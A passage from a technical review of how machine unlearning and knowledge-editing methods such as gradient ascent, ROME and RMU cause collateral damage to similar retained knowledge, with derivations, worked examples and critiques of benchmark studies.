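Suppose the forgotten examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the retained example is (0.7, 0.7, 0.14), as in the earlier illustration. The change in the retained logit is then 0.7 times the change in the first forgotten logit plus 0.7 times the change in the second. If random labels lower both forgotten logits by 2, the retained logit falls by 2.8, more than either of them. If one forgotten logit falls by 2 and the other rises by 2, the retained logit doesn't change. A large projection onto the forgotten examples therefore makes a retained example vulnerable, but the damage also depends on whether the changes in the forgotten logits add up or cancel. Random labels make these changes vary from run to run, and this variation affects a retained example only through its projection.

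This pattern holds only in short runs. With weight decay and enough steps, random labels drive every logit toward 0, so the model eventually predicts 50% for every example. Logits then change most on the examples that the retrained model predicts most confidently, whether or not those examples resemble the forgotten data. Dolgova and Stich point out that practitioners usually stop after a few passes over the data, long before this happens.

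Many methods fine-tune the model on retained data to repair the damage. Dolgova and Stich prove that, under the same assumptions and as weight decay approaches zero, training on the whole retain set together with the random labels eventually restores the correct logits on the retained training examples. It doesn't restore them on new examples nearby.

In a two-dimensional case, the retained example is (1, 0), with a correct logit of 5, and the forgotten example is (0.6, 0.8). The retrained model has parameters (5, 0), the shortest vector that fits the retained example, and gives the forgotten example a logit of 3. Random labels are right half the time, so on average they push that logit to 0. The only parameters that give the retained example a logit of 5 and the forgotten example a logit of 0 are (5, −3.75). For a new example between the two, at (0.8, 0.6), the retrained model gives a logit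 of 4, or a probability of 98%, and the unlearned model gives 1.75, or 85%. Fine-tuning on the retained example can't correct this because the unlearned model already fits that example perfectly.

The error comes from setting the forgotten example's target to 0. With a target of 3, the unlearned model would match the retrained one everywhere. Dolgova and Stich's own method, Local Teacher Distillation, therefore replaces the random labels with estimates of what a retrained model would predict.

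### When the method protects retained data

Gradient difference also trains on retained examples, and this changes which kind of similarity matters. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, work out the exact result for linear regression. For one forgotten example, the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models on q differ by

(w/n) k(q, f) e_f / (1 − (w/n) k(f, f)), with k(a, b) = x_aᵀ H⁻¹ x_b

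The weight w sets how strongly the method raises the forget loss, n is the number of training examples, and e_f is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example. The matrix H measures how much the retained representations vary in each direction, plus a small constant for regularization, which makes k a whitened similarity.

Suppose the retained examples vary a lot in the first of two directions and little in the second, so that H has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a cosine of 0.71 with the forgotten example, (1, 1). But their whitened similarities to it are 0.25 and 4, so the output on (0, 1) changes sixteen times as much, because the retained data constrain the second parameter much less than the first.

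The denominator of the formula is the same for every q, so as (w/n) k(f, f) approaches 1, all the differences grow without limit, in fixed proportion to one another. An unusual forgotten example has a large k(f, f), so this happens at a lower weight w. With several forgotten examples, the way their errors combine can also change the ranking of the differences.

For gradient ascent without a retain term, the corresponding formula uses ordinary inner products. The similarity measure used in a forecast therefore needs to match the removal method. Whitening should help when the method protects retained data throughout, but is less justified otherwise.

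### Digits and couches

Dolgova and Stich tested their predictions on neural networks. In the handwritten-digit experiment, they removed every 9 by gradient ascent or by random labeling without fine-tuning, then compared accuracy on the other nine digits with a retrained classifier's. Under both methods, digits closer to 9 in representation space lost more accuracy on average over ten repeats, but the experiment covered only nine neighbors of a single target.

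In the couch experiment, which used CIFAR-100, the accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | All retained pictures | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labeling | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| SalUn | 94.3 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 43.0 |
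| Fine-tuning on retained pictures only | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 |

On retained couches, gradient ascent fell 33 points short of retraining, compared with 25 points for influence unlearning. Its accuracy was almost the same on retained couches as on deleted ones. It lowered accuracy on couches generally, as expected from the theory when the two groups have nearly the same representations.

Fine-tuning alone is a useful control because it never trains on the deleted pictures. Performance fell by 5.8 points across all retained pictures and 4.5 on the retained couches, so the damage wasn't concentrated near the deleted data. This suggests that the other methods concentrate damage there because of how they treat the forget set, not simply because couches are a fragile class.

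Retained couches belong to the same concept as the deleted ones, however, so these accuracies reveal little about the neighbors of couches, such as chairs and beds. In another, more relevant analysis, Dolgova and Stich sorted all the retained and test pictures by their cosine similarity to the average deleted couch. Accuracy and confidence dropped most among the most similar pictures. About 1,000 retained pictures had a similarity above roughly 0.75. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so at most 250 of these were couches, and the affected region must include other classes. A single step of gradient ascent produced the same pattern relative to the original model.

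The result for fine-tuning fits the theory less well. Random labeling took about as long as fine-tuning alone, which suggests that it also trained on the retained pictures. In that case, the theorem predicts that unlearning would damage predictions on new examples but that those on training examples would be repaired. Instead, accuracy on retained couches stayed 11 points below the retrained model's, while accuracy on new couches was within a point of it. However, the theorem describes training that has fully converged, and Dolgova and Stich ran only 20 passes over the data. Accuracy can also stay the same when confidence changes, and accuracy on new couches varied by about six points between runs.

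The damage varied much more than similarity alone would explain. When Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment on five other classes, influence unlearning left 98% accuracy on retained pictures of roads and 0% on retained pictures of oak trees, though in both cases the deleted pictures came from the same class as the retained ones. Part of the variation may come from how the researchers tuned each method. They preferred settings that kept accuracy on the affected class above 70% and, among those, chose the one with the lowest accuracy on the deleted pictures, a rule that permits considerable damage to the class.

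Deleting 90% of the couches made the effect larger. After influence unlearning, the model correctly classified 17.6% of the retained couches, against 98.8% after retraining, while its accuracy on all retained pictures was still 97.8%. The problem also appeared in a transformer trained on photographs of house numbers. With 90% of the 9s deleted, random labeling kept overall accuracy at 99.6%, but the model correctly classified only 36.3% of the retained 9s. With half of the 9s deleted, gradient ascent did not harm the retained ones, but it also left accuracy on the deleted ones at 100%, so this result is little evidence that the method can remove examples without harming similar ones.

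### Where the derivation stops holding

The first-order rule describes one small step, but real unlearning takes many. In *UNO* (2025), 49 steps of gradient ascent on the digit 1 made an image generator forget every other digit too. When everything is forgotten, similarity can't predict which concepts are damaged more. In *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues found that most runs of gradient ascent on a small image classifier either barely changed the model or severely damaged it. Similarity may therefore be useful for predicting damage from gradient ascent only in a narrow range between those outcomes.

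They also prove that in logistic regression with correlated forget and retain sets, gradient difference can move the parameters away from the retrained solution from the start, so that leaving the model alone would be better. A toy classifier shows the extreme case, in which some forget and retain points are identical. It has 14 training points, four of them at the same position, and the task is to forget two of those four. Raising the loss on those two cancels out lowering it on the other two, so the classifier fits the data as if all four were gone, and it misclassifies both of the retained points at that position. A classifier retrained on the 12 remaining points gets only one of them wrong. Fine-tuning after unlearning may not help, because the parameters can settle at a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss even though a better solution exists.

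Curvature, the way a gradient changes as the parameters move, causes errors even in a single step. For any smooth model, the next term after the first-order rule is

½ η² (∇L_f)ᵀ H_q ∇L_f

where H_q is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on q. In linear regression, this is the squared-similarity term derived above. In a deep network, H_q depends on the current parameters and on every layer, so two neighbors with equal cosines can lose different amounts.

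The representations also change during unlearning. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) describes how the inner products between gradients change as a network learns, and notes that they stay nearly constant only in very wide networks trained with small steps. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) gives the theory for that limit. As layers get wider, activations move less from their initial values, however many steps training takes, and similarities measured at the start continue to apply.

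A forecast of which neighbors will be hurt most can still work if one example's influence on others changes somewhat during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) assumes only that the relative influence, such as the ranking of the affected examples, stays fairly stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that this is roughly true when developers fine-tune language models. That evidence may not apply to gradient ascent, which can change a model much more than ordinary fine-tuning, where the model usually fits new data while keeping most of what it knows.

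Tests by Zhao and colleagues show that their formula quickly loses accuracy outside the theory's conditions. They applied it to gradient difference on a small digit classifier and on the last layers of a photograph classifier. The predicted and actual output changes on retained examples had average correlations of 0.72 to 0.95, or 0.40 to 0.74 when ordinary inner products replaced whitened similarity. But these runs started at the retrained model and ended very close to it. In one check that started from the original model, as a developer would have to, the correlation on the forgotten examples was about zero.

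They then tried a simplified version on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, using the invented authors from TOFU. Before unlearning, they computed a score for each retained example. They then compared it with the gap between the unlearned model's loss on that example and a retrained model's. The rank correlations were between 0.26 and 0.49 across three methods, much better than chance. But in four of five comparisons, a simpler score did better, either the length of the example's gradient or the model's original loss on the example. Neither of these depends on what the model is forgetting.

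## How editing one fact disturbs other facts

Some knowledge editors change a model with a single formula instead of many training steps. Their side effects are easier to calculate, because the formula gives the exact change in the edited layer's output for any other input. The best-known is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

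### A layer as a store of keys and values

Each layer of a language model contains a two-step network. The first step turns the hidden state of a word or word fragment into a long list of activations, and the second multiplies this list by a matrix W. Meng and colleagues treat the list as a key, k, and the product Wk as the value stored under that key. When GPT-2 XL processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", the last fragment of "Space Needle" produces a key that retrieves a value carrying facts about the Space Needle. Later layers use that value to produce the answer "Seattle".

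To find where this happens, Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time. Among the two-step networks, restoring those in the middle layers at the last fragment of the name did the most to bring the answer back.

Moving the Space Needle to Paris with ROME takes three steps:

1. Average the key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. The result is k*.
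2. Search for a value, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes as little as possible how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that the layer returns v* for k*, while keeping the squared error on the keys already stored as small as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is the uncentered covariance of the keys, which measures how large keys tend to be in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text.

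### The share of an edit that reaches another fact

Multiplying the new matrix by some other key k, and subtracting the old output, gives

W′k − Wk = s(k) × (v* − Wk*), where s(k) = (kᵀC⁻¹k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The edit therefore moves the layer's output for every key along the same line, and s(k) is the share of the full edit that key k receives. The edited key has a share of 1. The numerator of s(k) is the similarity between k and the edited key, which is whitened because the third step protects the keys already stored. Like κ, the share is asymmetric, because its denominator is specific to the edited key.

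Suppose C is the matrix from the previous section's whitening example, with 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the edited key is (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 4), the denominator is 4.25, and three other keys receive these shares:

| Other key | Cosine with the edited key | Share of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.25/4.25 = 6% |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 4/4.25 = 94% |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −3.75/4.25 = −88% |

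As before, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same cosine with the edited key but very different whitened similarities to it, so (1, 0) is almost untouched and (0, 1) receives nearly the whole edit. The output for (1, −1) moves almost as far as the edited key's, in the opposite direction, even though the two keys are perpendicular and a forecast based on cosine would predict no damage.

The share is exact only for the output of the edited layer. Whether the model's answer changes also depends on the later layers, how strongly the model preferred its old answer, and the content of the neighboring fact. The vector v* − Wk* roughly removes "Seattle" and adds "Paris", which could make the model place another Seattle landmark in Paris but might affect a landmark in Rome quite differently.

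The same algebra applies to some methods that erase concepts from image generators. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) recompute the matrices that pass the prompt's words to the image generator. They do this by solving a least-squares problem over the concepts to erase and the concepts to preserve. When one concept is erased, the share has the same form as before, except that C is built from the preserved concepts and 1 is added to the denominator.

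### What happens after many edits

ROME and similar editors can ruin a model after dozens or hundreds of edits. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) explain this by adding up the shares. After n edits, the value stored for an unedited fact with key k has moved by

Σ sᵢ(k) × (vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the edits and Wᵢ₋₁ is the matrix just before edit i. The total is certain to be zero only if every share is zero, which requires the keys to be perpendicular after whitening. A model that stores more facts than it has dimensions can't keep them all perpendicular, a condition known as superposition.

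Hu and colleagues computed the shares among 128 subjects in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. Every layer of every model had nonzero shares. Most were close to zero, with a few large exceptions, and they clustered more tightly around zero in larger models of the same family. This suggests that a typical edit barely affects most facts and strongly affects a few, which a forecast would need to identify.

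Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky are a large exception, with a share of 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J. Changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer should therefore change Bukovsky's too. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also have a share of 1.00. Spelling may explain such pairs better than the close relation in meaning that Hu and colleagues suggest. In GPT-J, the two-step network in the first layer receives only the current word fragment, because it runs in parallel with the part of the layer that brings in earlier words. Two names that end in the same fragment, such as "ovsky" or "1", would have identical keys whatever they refer to. ROME normally edits middle layers, where earlier words have had more influence.

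The study measured shares between keys but not the damage after real edits, so its explanation of why models fail depends on the derivation. The total disturbance also depends on whether the small disturbances add up or cancel. If 1,000 edits each moved a stored value by 0.01, the total change would be 10 if they all moved it in the same direction, but about 0.3 if the directions were random.

Later work suggests that the disturbances from successive edits often add up. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) reports that successive edits to models that handle both text and images changed the parameters in mostly similar directions, and that the directions grew more similar as editing continued. The values matter as well as the keys, since interference between two edits grows with the inner product of their residuals (the vectors v − Wk that each edit adds), according to *Capacity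 Allocation at the Source* (2026).

Two edits interfere most when they concern the same subject. ROME takes its key from the subject's name, so "Apple's chief executive" and "Apple's headquarters" have almost the same key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) tested this on GPT-J with MEMIT, a version of ROME that can insert many facts at once. The cosine similarity between the keys of two facts about one subject was close to 1, and the first edit survived the second much less often than when the subjects differed.

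### A challenge to whitening

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue that editing methods don't need the covariance matrix C to protect other subjects. They found an average cosine of only 0.04 between the keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B, and they report a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. If keys are nearly perpendicular, an edit without whitening will have little effect on most other subjects.

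They also found that using C can do harm. The key for a subject changes slightly when a user asks a question instead of completing a statement, and C⁻¹ magnifies the part of this difference that lies in rarely used directions. When they edited several facts about one subject together, rephrasing the prompt shifted the edit's effect by about 26 units on average, but the new answer held only for shifts of up to about 23. Replacing C with the identity matrix, which removes the whitening, reduced the average shift to about 17.

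This is a good reason to reconsider using C in editors, but it doesn't show that plain cosine predicts the side effects of editors that use C. The average cosine could be 0.04 even if a few pairs were nearly identical, and most of the damage may occur in those pairs. Perpendicular keys can also receive a large share after whitening, as (1, −1) does above. As with unlearning methods, the measure needs to match the editor, with an ordinary inner product for editors that omit C and a whitened one for editors that use it.

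### RippleEdits

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the RippleEdits test set to separate wanted changes in a model's answers from unwanted ones. Calculating the disturbance to a layer doesn't make this distinction. The test set contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects, all from Wikidata, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

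One example adds a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, to the musician Prince. The six kinds of test are:

| Test | What should happen after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe |
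| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The first four tests check for changes that should follow from the edit, and the last two check facts that should not change. Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. On the relation specificity questions, GPT-2 XL kept 38% of its correct answers after ROME edits and 39% after MEMIT edits, averaged over the three groups of facts.

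Some of this loss may not come from changed parameters. Cohen and colleagues also left the model unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the random facts, LLaMA-7B then answered 70% of the relation specificity questions correctly, compared with 39% after ROME. Mentioning a new fact can therefore change answers unrelated to it, and similarity between stored facts may not predict these errors.

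RippleEdits also covers only a small part of the possible collateral damage. Both of its tests for facts that should not change use questions about the edited subject, and the preservation test averages only about half a question per edit. If an edit changes the capital of France, RippleEdits doesn't check whether the model still gives the correct population of Poland. Facts about one subject also have nearly the same key, so the share s(k) is close to 1 for all of them and can't explain why an edit to Prince's siblings changes the model's answer about his mother but not about his birthplace.

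### Gradient similarity and the wanted consequences

Gradients can distinguish facts about the same subject, because they depend on the question and the answer as well as the name. Qin and colleagues tested gradient similarity mainly on the popular facts in RippleEdits, with ROME and MEMIT as the editors. They measured how well each edit had spread in three ways:

- the proportion of 50 sampled answers that contained the correct new answer
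- the rise in the log-probability of the correct new answer
- that rise divided by the rise for the edited fact itself.

The correlation of up to 0.85 mentioned earlier comes from the four tests of wanted consequences. The points in Qin and colleagues' plots form two separate clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. The gap between these clusters could produce most of the correlation, which may be much weaker within each cluster. The correlation also doesn't show that storing facts in similar parameters causes an edit to spread.

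In two of the failures that Qin and colleagues describe, an edit spreads too far. In the first, the edited models also completed the negated statement about Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, described earlier, with "Syria". In the second, called over-rippling, a model asked which language DiCaprio speaks may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was much more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

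Qin and colleagues say that gradient similarity is often very low in their failure cases. That fits edits that don't carry over from English to Chinese, but similarity is high in the negation case, and in over-rippling it is high for the wrong answer. The negation and over-rippling cases suggest that gradient similarity can help predict unwanted changes, which makes the result of the paper's preservation tests more surprising.

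### What the missing correlation means

Qin and colleagues' null result for facts that should stay the same comes from the preservation and relation specificity questions. It is evidence against using gradient similarity to forecast collateral damage. But they counted gains in log-probability as positive and losses as negative, which can hide a real relationship.

Suppose two facts have a gradient similarity of 0.1 to the edited fact, and their log-probabilities change by +0.1 and −0.1. Two other facts have a similarity of 0.9 and change by +2 and −2. The average change is zero for both pairs, and so is the correlation between similarity and signed change. But the more similar facts changed twenty times as much, and one of them had the only large drop.

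An edit may help some neighboring facts and hurt others because it lowers the probability of the old answer and raises the probability of a new one. The gradient rule from the previous section predicts that lowering the old answer's probability alone would hurt facts with similar gradients. Raising the new answer's probability can help or hurt a neighboring fact. Qin and colleagues' score misses this second effect because it uses only the gradient of the old answer. It also compares gradients over the whole model, while ROME changes one matrix with a formula that doesn't follow the gradient.

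*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, by Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), offers evidence that the signs of the changes matter. They measured the absolute change in log-probability on facts that should have stayed the same, so that gains and losses couldn't cancel. They tested five editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama3-8B, using 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact for each model. The rank correlation between this absolute change and gradient similarity ranged from 0.31 to 0.60. It was about 0.54 for GPT-2 XL with both ROME and MEMIT, a model and editors that Qin and colleagues also used.

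This doesn't prove that signed changes caused the earlier null result, because the facts were different too. Baser and colleagues drew pairs from a collection with more than 6,000 subjects, while the questions in RippleEdits are about the edited subject. Baser and colleagues also chose pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to produce higher correlations than random sampling does. Rescoring the original RippleEdits answers by absolute change would be a better test because the facts would stay the same.

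Even a measure that correlates strongly with absolute change would predict disturbance rather than damage, because absolute change also counts improvements. For example, the correct answer about Prince's mother may become more likely after the edit. To forecast damage, a developer needs a score that counts only losses, such as the fall in the correct answer's probability or the proportion of correct answers that become wrong.

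### Hidden states compared with gradients

Baser and colleagues' measure, CLaRE, is the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states at the last token of the subject's name, about a third of the way through the model. It requires no gradients. Its rank correlation with the absolute change in log-probability ranged from 0.70 to 0.85, higher than gradient similarity's for every model and editing method. This supports the idea in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) that unwanted side effects come mainly from correlations inside the model rather than links in a knowledge graph.

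The exact size of CLaRE's advantage is uncertain. For Llama3-8B, Baser and colleagues report correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the overall shift in the model's output scores. They report correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for the same layer and measure in another analysis, which they describe as using the same pairs.

Their plots also suggest a threshold at a cosine of about 0.7, below which edits changed other facts very little. Above it, the changes grew quickly but also varied more. When an edit moved Denmark's capital to London, GPT-2 XL's log-probability for Stockholm as Sweden's capital changed by only 0.07, despite a cosine of 0.88. Some of the other examples of small effects are less convincing. Changing Italy's official language to French shifted the log-probability of Dutch for the Dutch Republic by 2.12, a factor of about eight in probability if the logarithms are natural.

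In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied five editors to GPT-J and recorded how often a correct answer that should have stayed the same became wrong. The average rate was 65%. AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to directions that a sample of protected keys doesn't use, had the highest rate, 71%.

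Huang and colleagues found that edits did more damage when their keys were closer to those of the facts to be preserved. A dense cluster of preserved facts was the clearest warning sign. A measure of how facts move together in parameter space was associated with wanted consequences for most editing methods, but only weakly with damage. This resembles the contrast that Qin and colleagues found, and cancellation between gains and losses can't explain it here because the damage score counts only losses. Because Huang and colleagues grouped whole edits by these measures, their results help predict which edits will do more damage, but not which facts around a given edit will be damaged.

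None of these studies compares the whitened share s(k) with measured damage, although s(k) is the measure with the strongest mathematical justification for ROME. Baser and colleagues use plain cosine between hidden states, Huang and colleagues use plain cosine between keys, and Hu and colleagues compute s(k) but don't test the edited model's answers.

The evidence from the newest models concerns a different kind of editing and a cruder measure of similarity. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Qwen and Gemma models with between 2 and 31 billion parameters on false facts. They then checked about 139,000 pairs of an edited fact and a connected fact that the model had previously answered correctly. Similarity in spelling between the two subjects' names had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether the answer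 about the connected fact became wrong. Among pairs with nearly identical names, which made up less than 1% of the total, 64% of these answers became wrong, compared with about 35% for pairs with dissimilar names. The popularity of the answer was a better predictor, but the study didn't test whether similarity in the model's internal representations predicted which answers would change.

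## Language models: how damage falls with distance from the removed topic

Developers who unlearn a whole topic have no formula like ROME's for calculating the side effects, so they have to unlearn the topic first and then test the model on subjects at increasing distances from it. The largest such test is RippleBench, which Rinberg and colleagues released in December 2025 and later revised.

### Building RippleBench

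RippleBench starts from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues used to check whether Zephyr-7B had lost dangerous knowledge. A Wikipedia search and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, turn them into a much larger test in four steps:

1. Claude names the main topic of each question. This yields 584 seed topics, or 503 after merging duplicates.
2. The search returns the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each seed, using the bge-base embeddings described earlier.
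3. Claude extracts five to ten facts from each article.
4. Claude writes five multiple-choice questions from those facts.

Different seeds often lead to the same articles, so there are 352,961 distinct questions. Rinberg and colleagues test the original and unlearned models on them and plot the loss of accuracy against distance from the seed. Each step in rank has about 2,600 to 2,750 questions. For the topic *Influenza B virus*, the closest articles cover other flu viruses. Articles ranked between about 250 and 500 include *Herd immunity* and *DNA sequencing*, and those beyond 500 are unrelated to the topic.

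Rinberg and colleagues also had 61 crowd workers check the test, collecting more than 5,200 answers. In the ranking check described earlier, workers could choose one of the two topics, call them equal, or say they didn't know. They agreed with the ranking in 62% of all answers on biology topics and 43% on school subjects. Among the answers that chose one of the two topics, agreement was 81% for biology and 71% for school subjects.

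Another group of workers answered the questions. They got 71–76% right when they could read the extracted facts and 46–48% without them, and neither figure changed much with distance. Differences in question difficulty are therefore unlikely to explain why damage falls with distance. But the workers saw only the easier biology questions, because many of the others were too specialized for them.

### The shapes of the curves

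The main experiment used versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct that another team had unlearned with eight methods. Gradient difference, RMU and ELM are familiar from earlier. The other five are:

- RMU combined with adversarial training
- representation noising, which makes the activations on harmful text resemble random noise
- representation rerouting, which turns those activations towards unrelated directions
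- TAR (tamper attack resistance), which trains the model to withstand later attempts to restore the knowledge
- PB&J (pullback and project), which removes the target's directions from the activations.

The original model was about equally accurate at every distance. All eight unlearned models lost a lot of accuracy near the seeds, and nearly all of them recovered with distance. ELM's accuracy recovered smoothly, while TAR and gradient difference caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same eight methods on MMLU had found only minimal losses.

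Methods that suppressed the target more strongly also tended to damage distant topics more. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that all eight methods did non-trivial damage to them. That seems too strong for representation rerouting and PB&J, which they also describe as leaving accuracy on distant topics nearly unchanged.

The curves also depend on when unlearning stops. Over eight checkpoints, RMU's accuracy fell steadily. ELM's fell sharply at first and then partly recovered, and gradient difference did better at some intermediate checkpoints than at later ones. Stopping earlier or later could therefore change how the methods rank by collateral damage.

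### Distance from a seed and distance from the target

Each of these models had unlearned a whole domain, but RippleBench measures distance from one seed topic at a time, so an article can be far from one seed and right next to another. The 352,961 questions appear about 2.7 million times in the data, so the average question is counted at nearly eight different distances.

Suppose an article is the 5th closest to one seed, the 300th closest to another and the 600th closest to a third, and unlearning lowers accuracy on its questions by 20 points. The curve includes this loss at all three distances. Even if unlearning harmed only articles right next to a seed, the curve would show some damage at ranks 300 and 600. RippleBench therefore probably understates how quickly damage falls with distance, and some of the apparent damage to distant topics may be damage to close ones. Using only each article's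 distance from its nearest seed would avoid this. Rinberg and colleagues mention that option but chose to average for simplicity.

The curves are also averages over thousands of questions. They show that closer topics lose more on average, but not how much topics at the same distance differ. If half the topics at some distance lost 20 points and the other half lost none, the curve would show a loss of 10 points, even though no topic lost 10. A developer who wants to know whether a particular topic is at risk also needs to know that spread.

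It is harder to explain why accuracy fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular questions and phrasings instead of the underlying concept. However, RMU, as Li and colleagues designed it, trains on biology papers, not on the test questions.

WMDP tests specialist knowledge, while RippleBench tests facts from an encyclopedia. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as RMU's retain set, which may have protected the kind of facts that RippleBench tests.

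In RippleBench, 82% of the correct answers are B or C. A model would score 44% by always answering C but only 8% by always answering D. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this imbalance doesn't affect the loss of accuracy, since the original and unlearned models answer the same questions. But unlearning may change which letter a model picks when it can't identify the correct answer, which would raise or lower its score without any change in its knowledge.

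The wording of a prompt can bring a distant question closer to the removed topic. *RA²* (2026) gives an example in which a model unlearned with RMU was asked which pigment makes plants green. The model answered correctly when the question stood alone, but not when it followed a preface about a safety review that used terms such as "biosecurity". RippleBench asks each question without such a preface, so it may miss damage that appears when a user mentions the removed topic in passing.

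### Does the curve depend on the model?

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends on the unlearning method, not the model. Their evidence is strongest for ELM, which produced nearly identical curves in four models (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B). They say they also tested RMU in all four, but they ran it only in Llama and Zephyr. They ran the other six methods only in Llama.

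ELM may also be an unusually favorable case because it trains every model towards the same behavior, that of a model without knowledge of the subject. Different models may therefore end up with similar losses. Gradient difference doesn't train models towards a shared target behavior. Models with matching average curves could also differ in which topics are damaged.

### One forget set at a time

Su and colleagues avoid the problem of multiple seeds by unlearning one small forget set at a time. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then unlearned every set separately in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three methods:

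- gradient ascent
- NPO (negative preference optimization), which treats the text to be forgotten as a response to avoid
- UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

In all six combinations of model and method, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages about the same subject and least on other subjects. For Llama after gradient ascent, the average increases were 5.2-fold, 3.8-fold and 2.4-fold. Applying the ratio ρ defined earlier to these averages gives about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects, so even unrelated subjects were damaged about half as much as the forget set on a logarithmic scale.

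Damage falls less clearly with distance when measured by the model's answers. In the multiple-choice check mentioned earlier, again on Llama after gradient ascent, accuracy dropped by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects. The 0.7-point difference between the last two could easily be noise. The main difference is between the forgotten passages and everything else, so knowing that a topic belongs to the same subject does little to help predict the damage here.

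Su and colleagues also tested how well distance predicts damage. They computed the average embedding of each forget set and each test set with a separate embedding model. From the distance and cosine similarity between the two averages, they predicted ρ for forget sets from subjects that the predictor had not seen. They compared this with a predictor that also used features such as text length, variety of vocabulary and how similar the texts within each set were. For Llama, the rank correlations with the measured damage were:

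| Method | Distance and cosine only | All 80 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Distance was the strongest single feature, and the other features added nothing for UNDIAL. Distance and cosine left much of the ordering unexplained for NPO. The right-hand column warrants some caution because Su and colleagues also report a correlation of at least 0.86 for the full predictor with UNDIAL, apparently from the same procedure.

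### Distances measured inside the model

The distances in both studies come from outside the unlearned model, so they can't show whether the model represented the damaged topics as similar to the removed one. Dahal and colleagues measured similarity using the model's own hidden states. After unlearning, the model gave correct answers an average probability of 0.85 on the quarter of retained facts least similar to the forgotten ones, and 0.75 on the most similar quarter. The researchers conclude that unlearning mainly damages facts similar to the forgotten ones.

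Dahal and colleagues didn't subtract each fact's original probability, so part of this gap may have existed before unlearning. Under their method, the average probability over all retained facts fell from 0.916 to 0.852 for Llama-3-8B. This 0.064 drop is smaller than the 0.10 gap between the two quarters, so even a modest earlier difference could explain much of the gap.

The averages also suggest that damage does not increase steadily with similarity. If the figures for the quarters come from the same run, the two middle quarters must average about 0.90 for the overall average to be 0.852. The least similar facts would then have done worse than moderately similar ones. That pattern could still fit a similarity threshold above which damage rises.

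The range of similarities was also narrow because Dahal and colleagues chose retained facts far from the target in the knowledge graph. Their unlearning method also trains on facts close to the target, which may have reduced the difference between the quarters.

Dahal and colleagues support the result with a short proof. Suppose an update changes the parameters by Δθ and moves the representation of the forgotten fact, zᵢ, by Δzᵢ. The representation of another fact, zⱼ, then moves by at least

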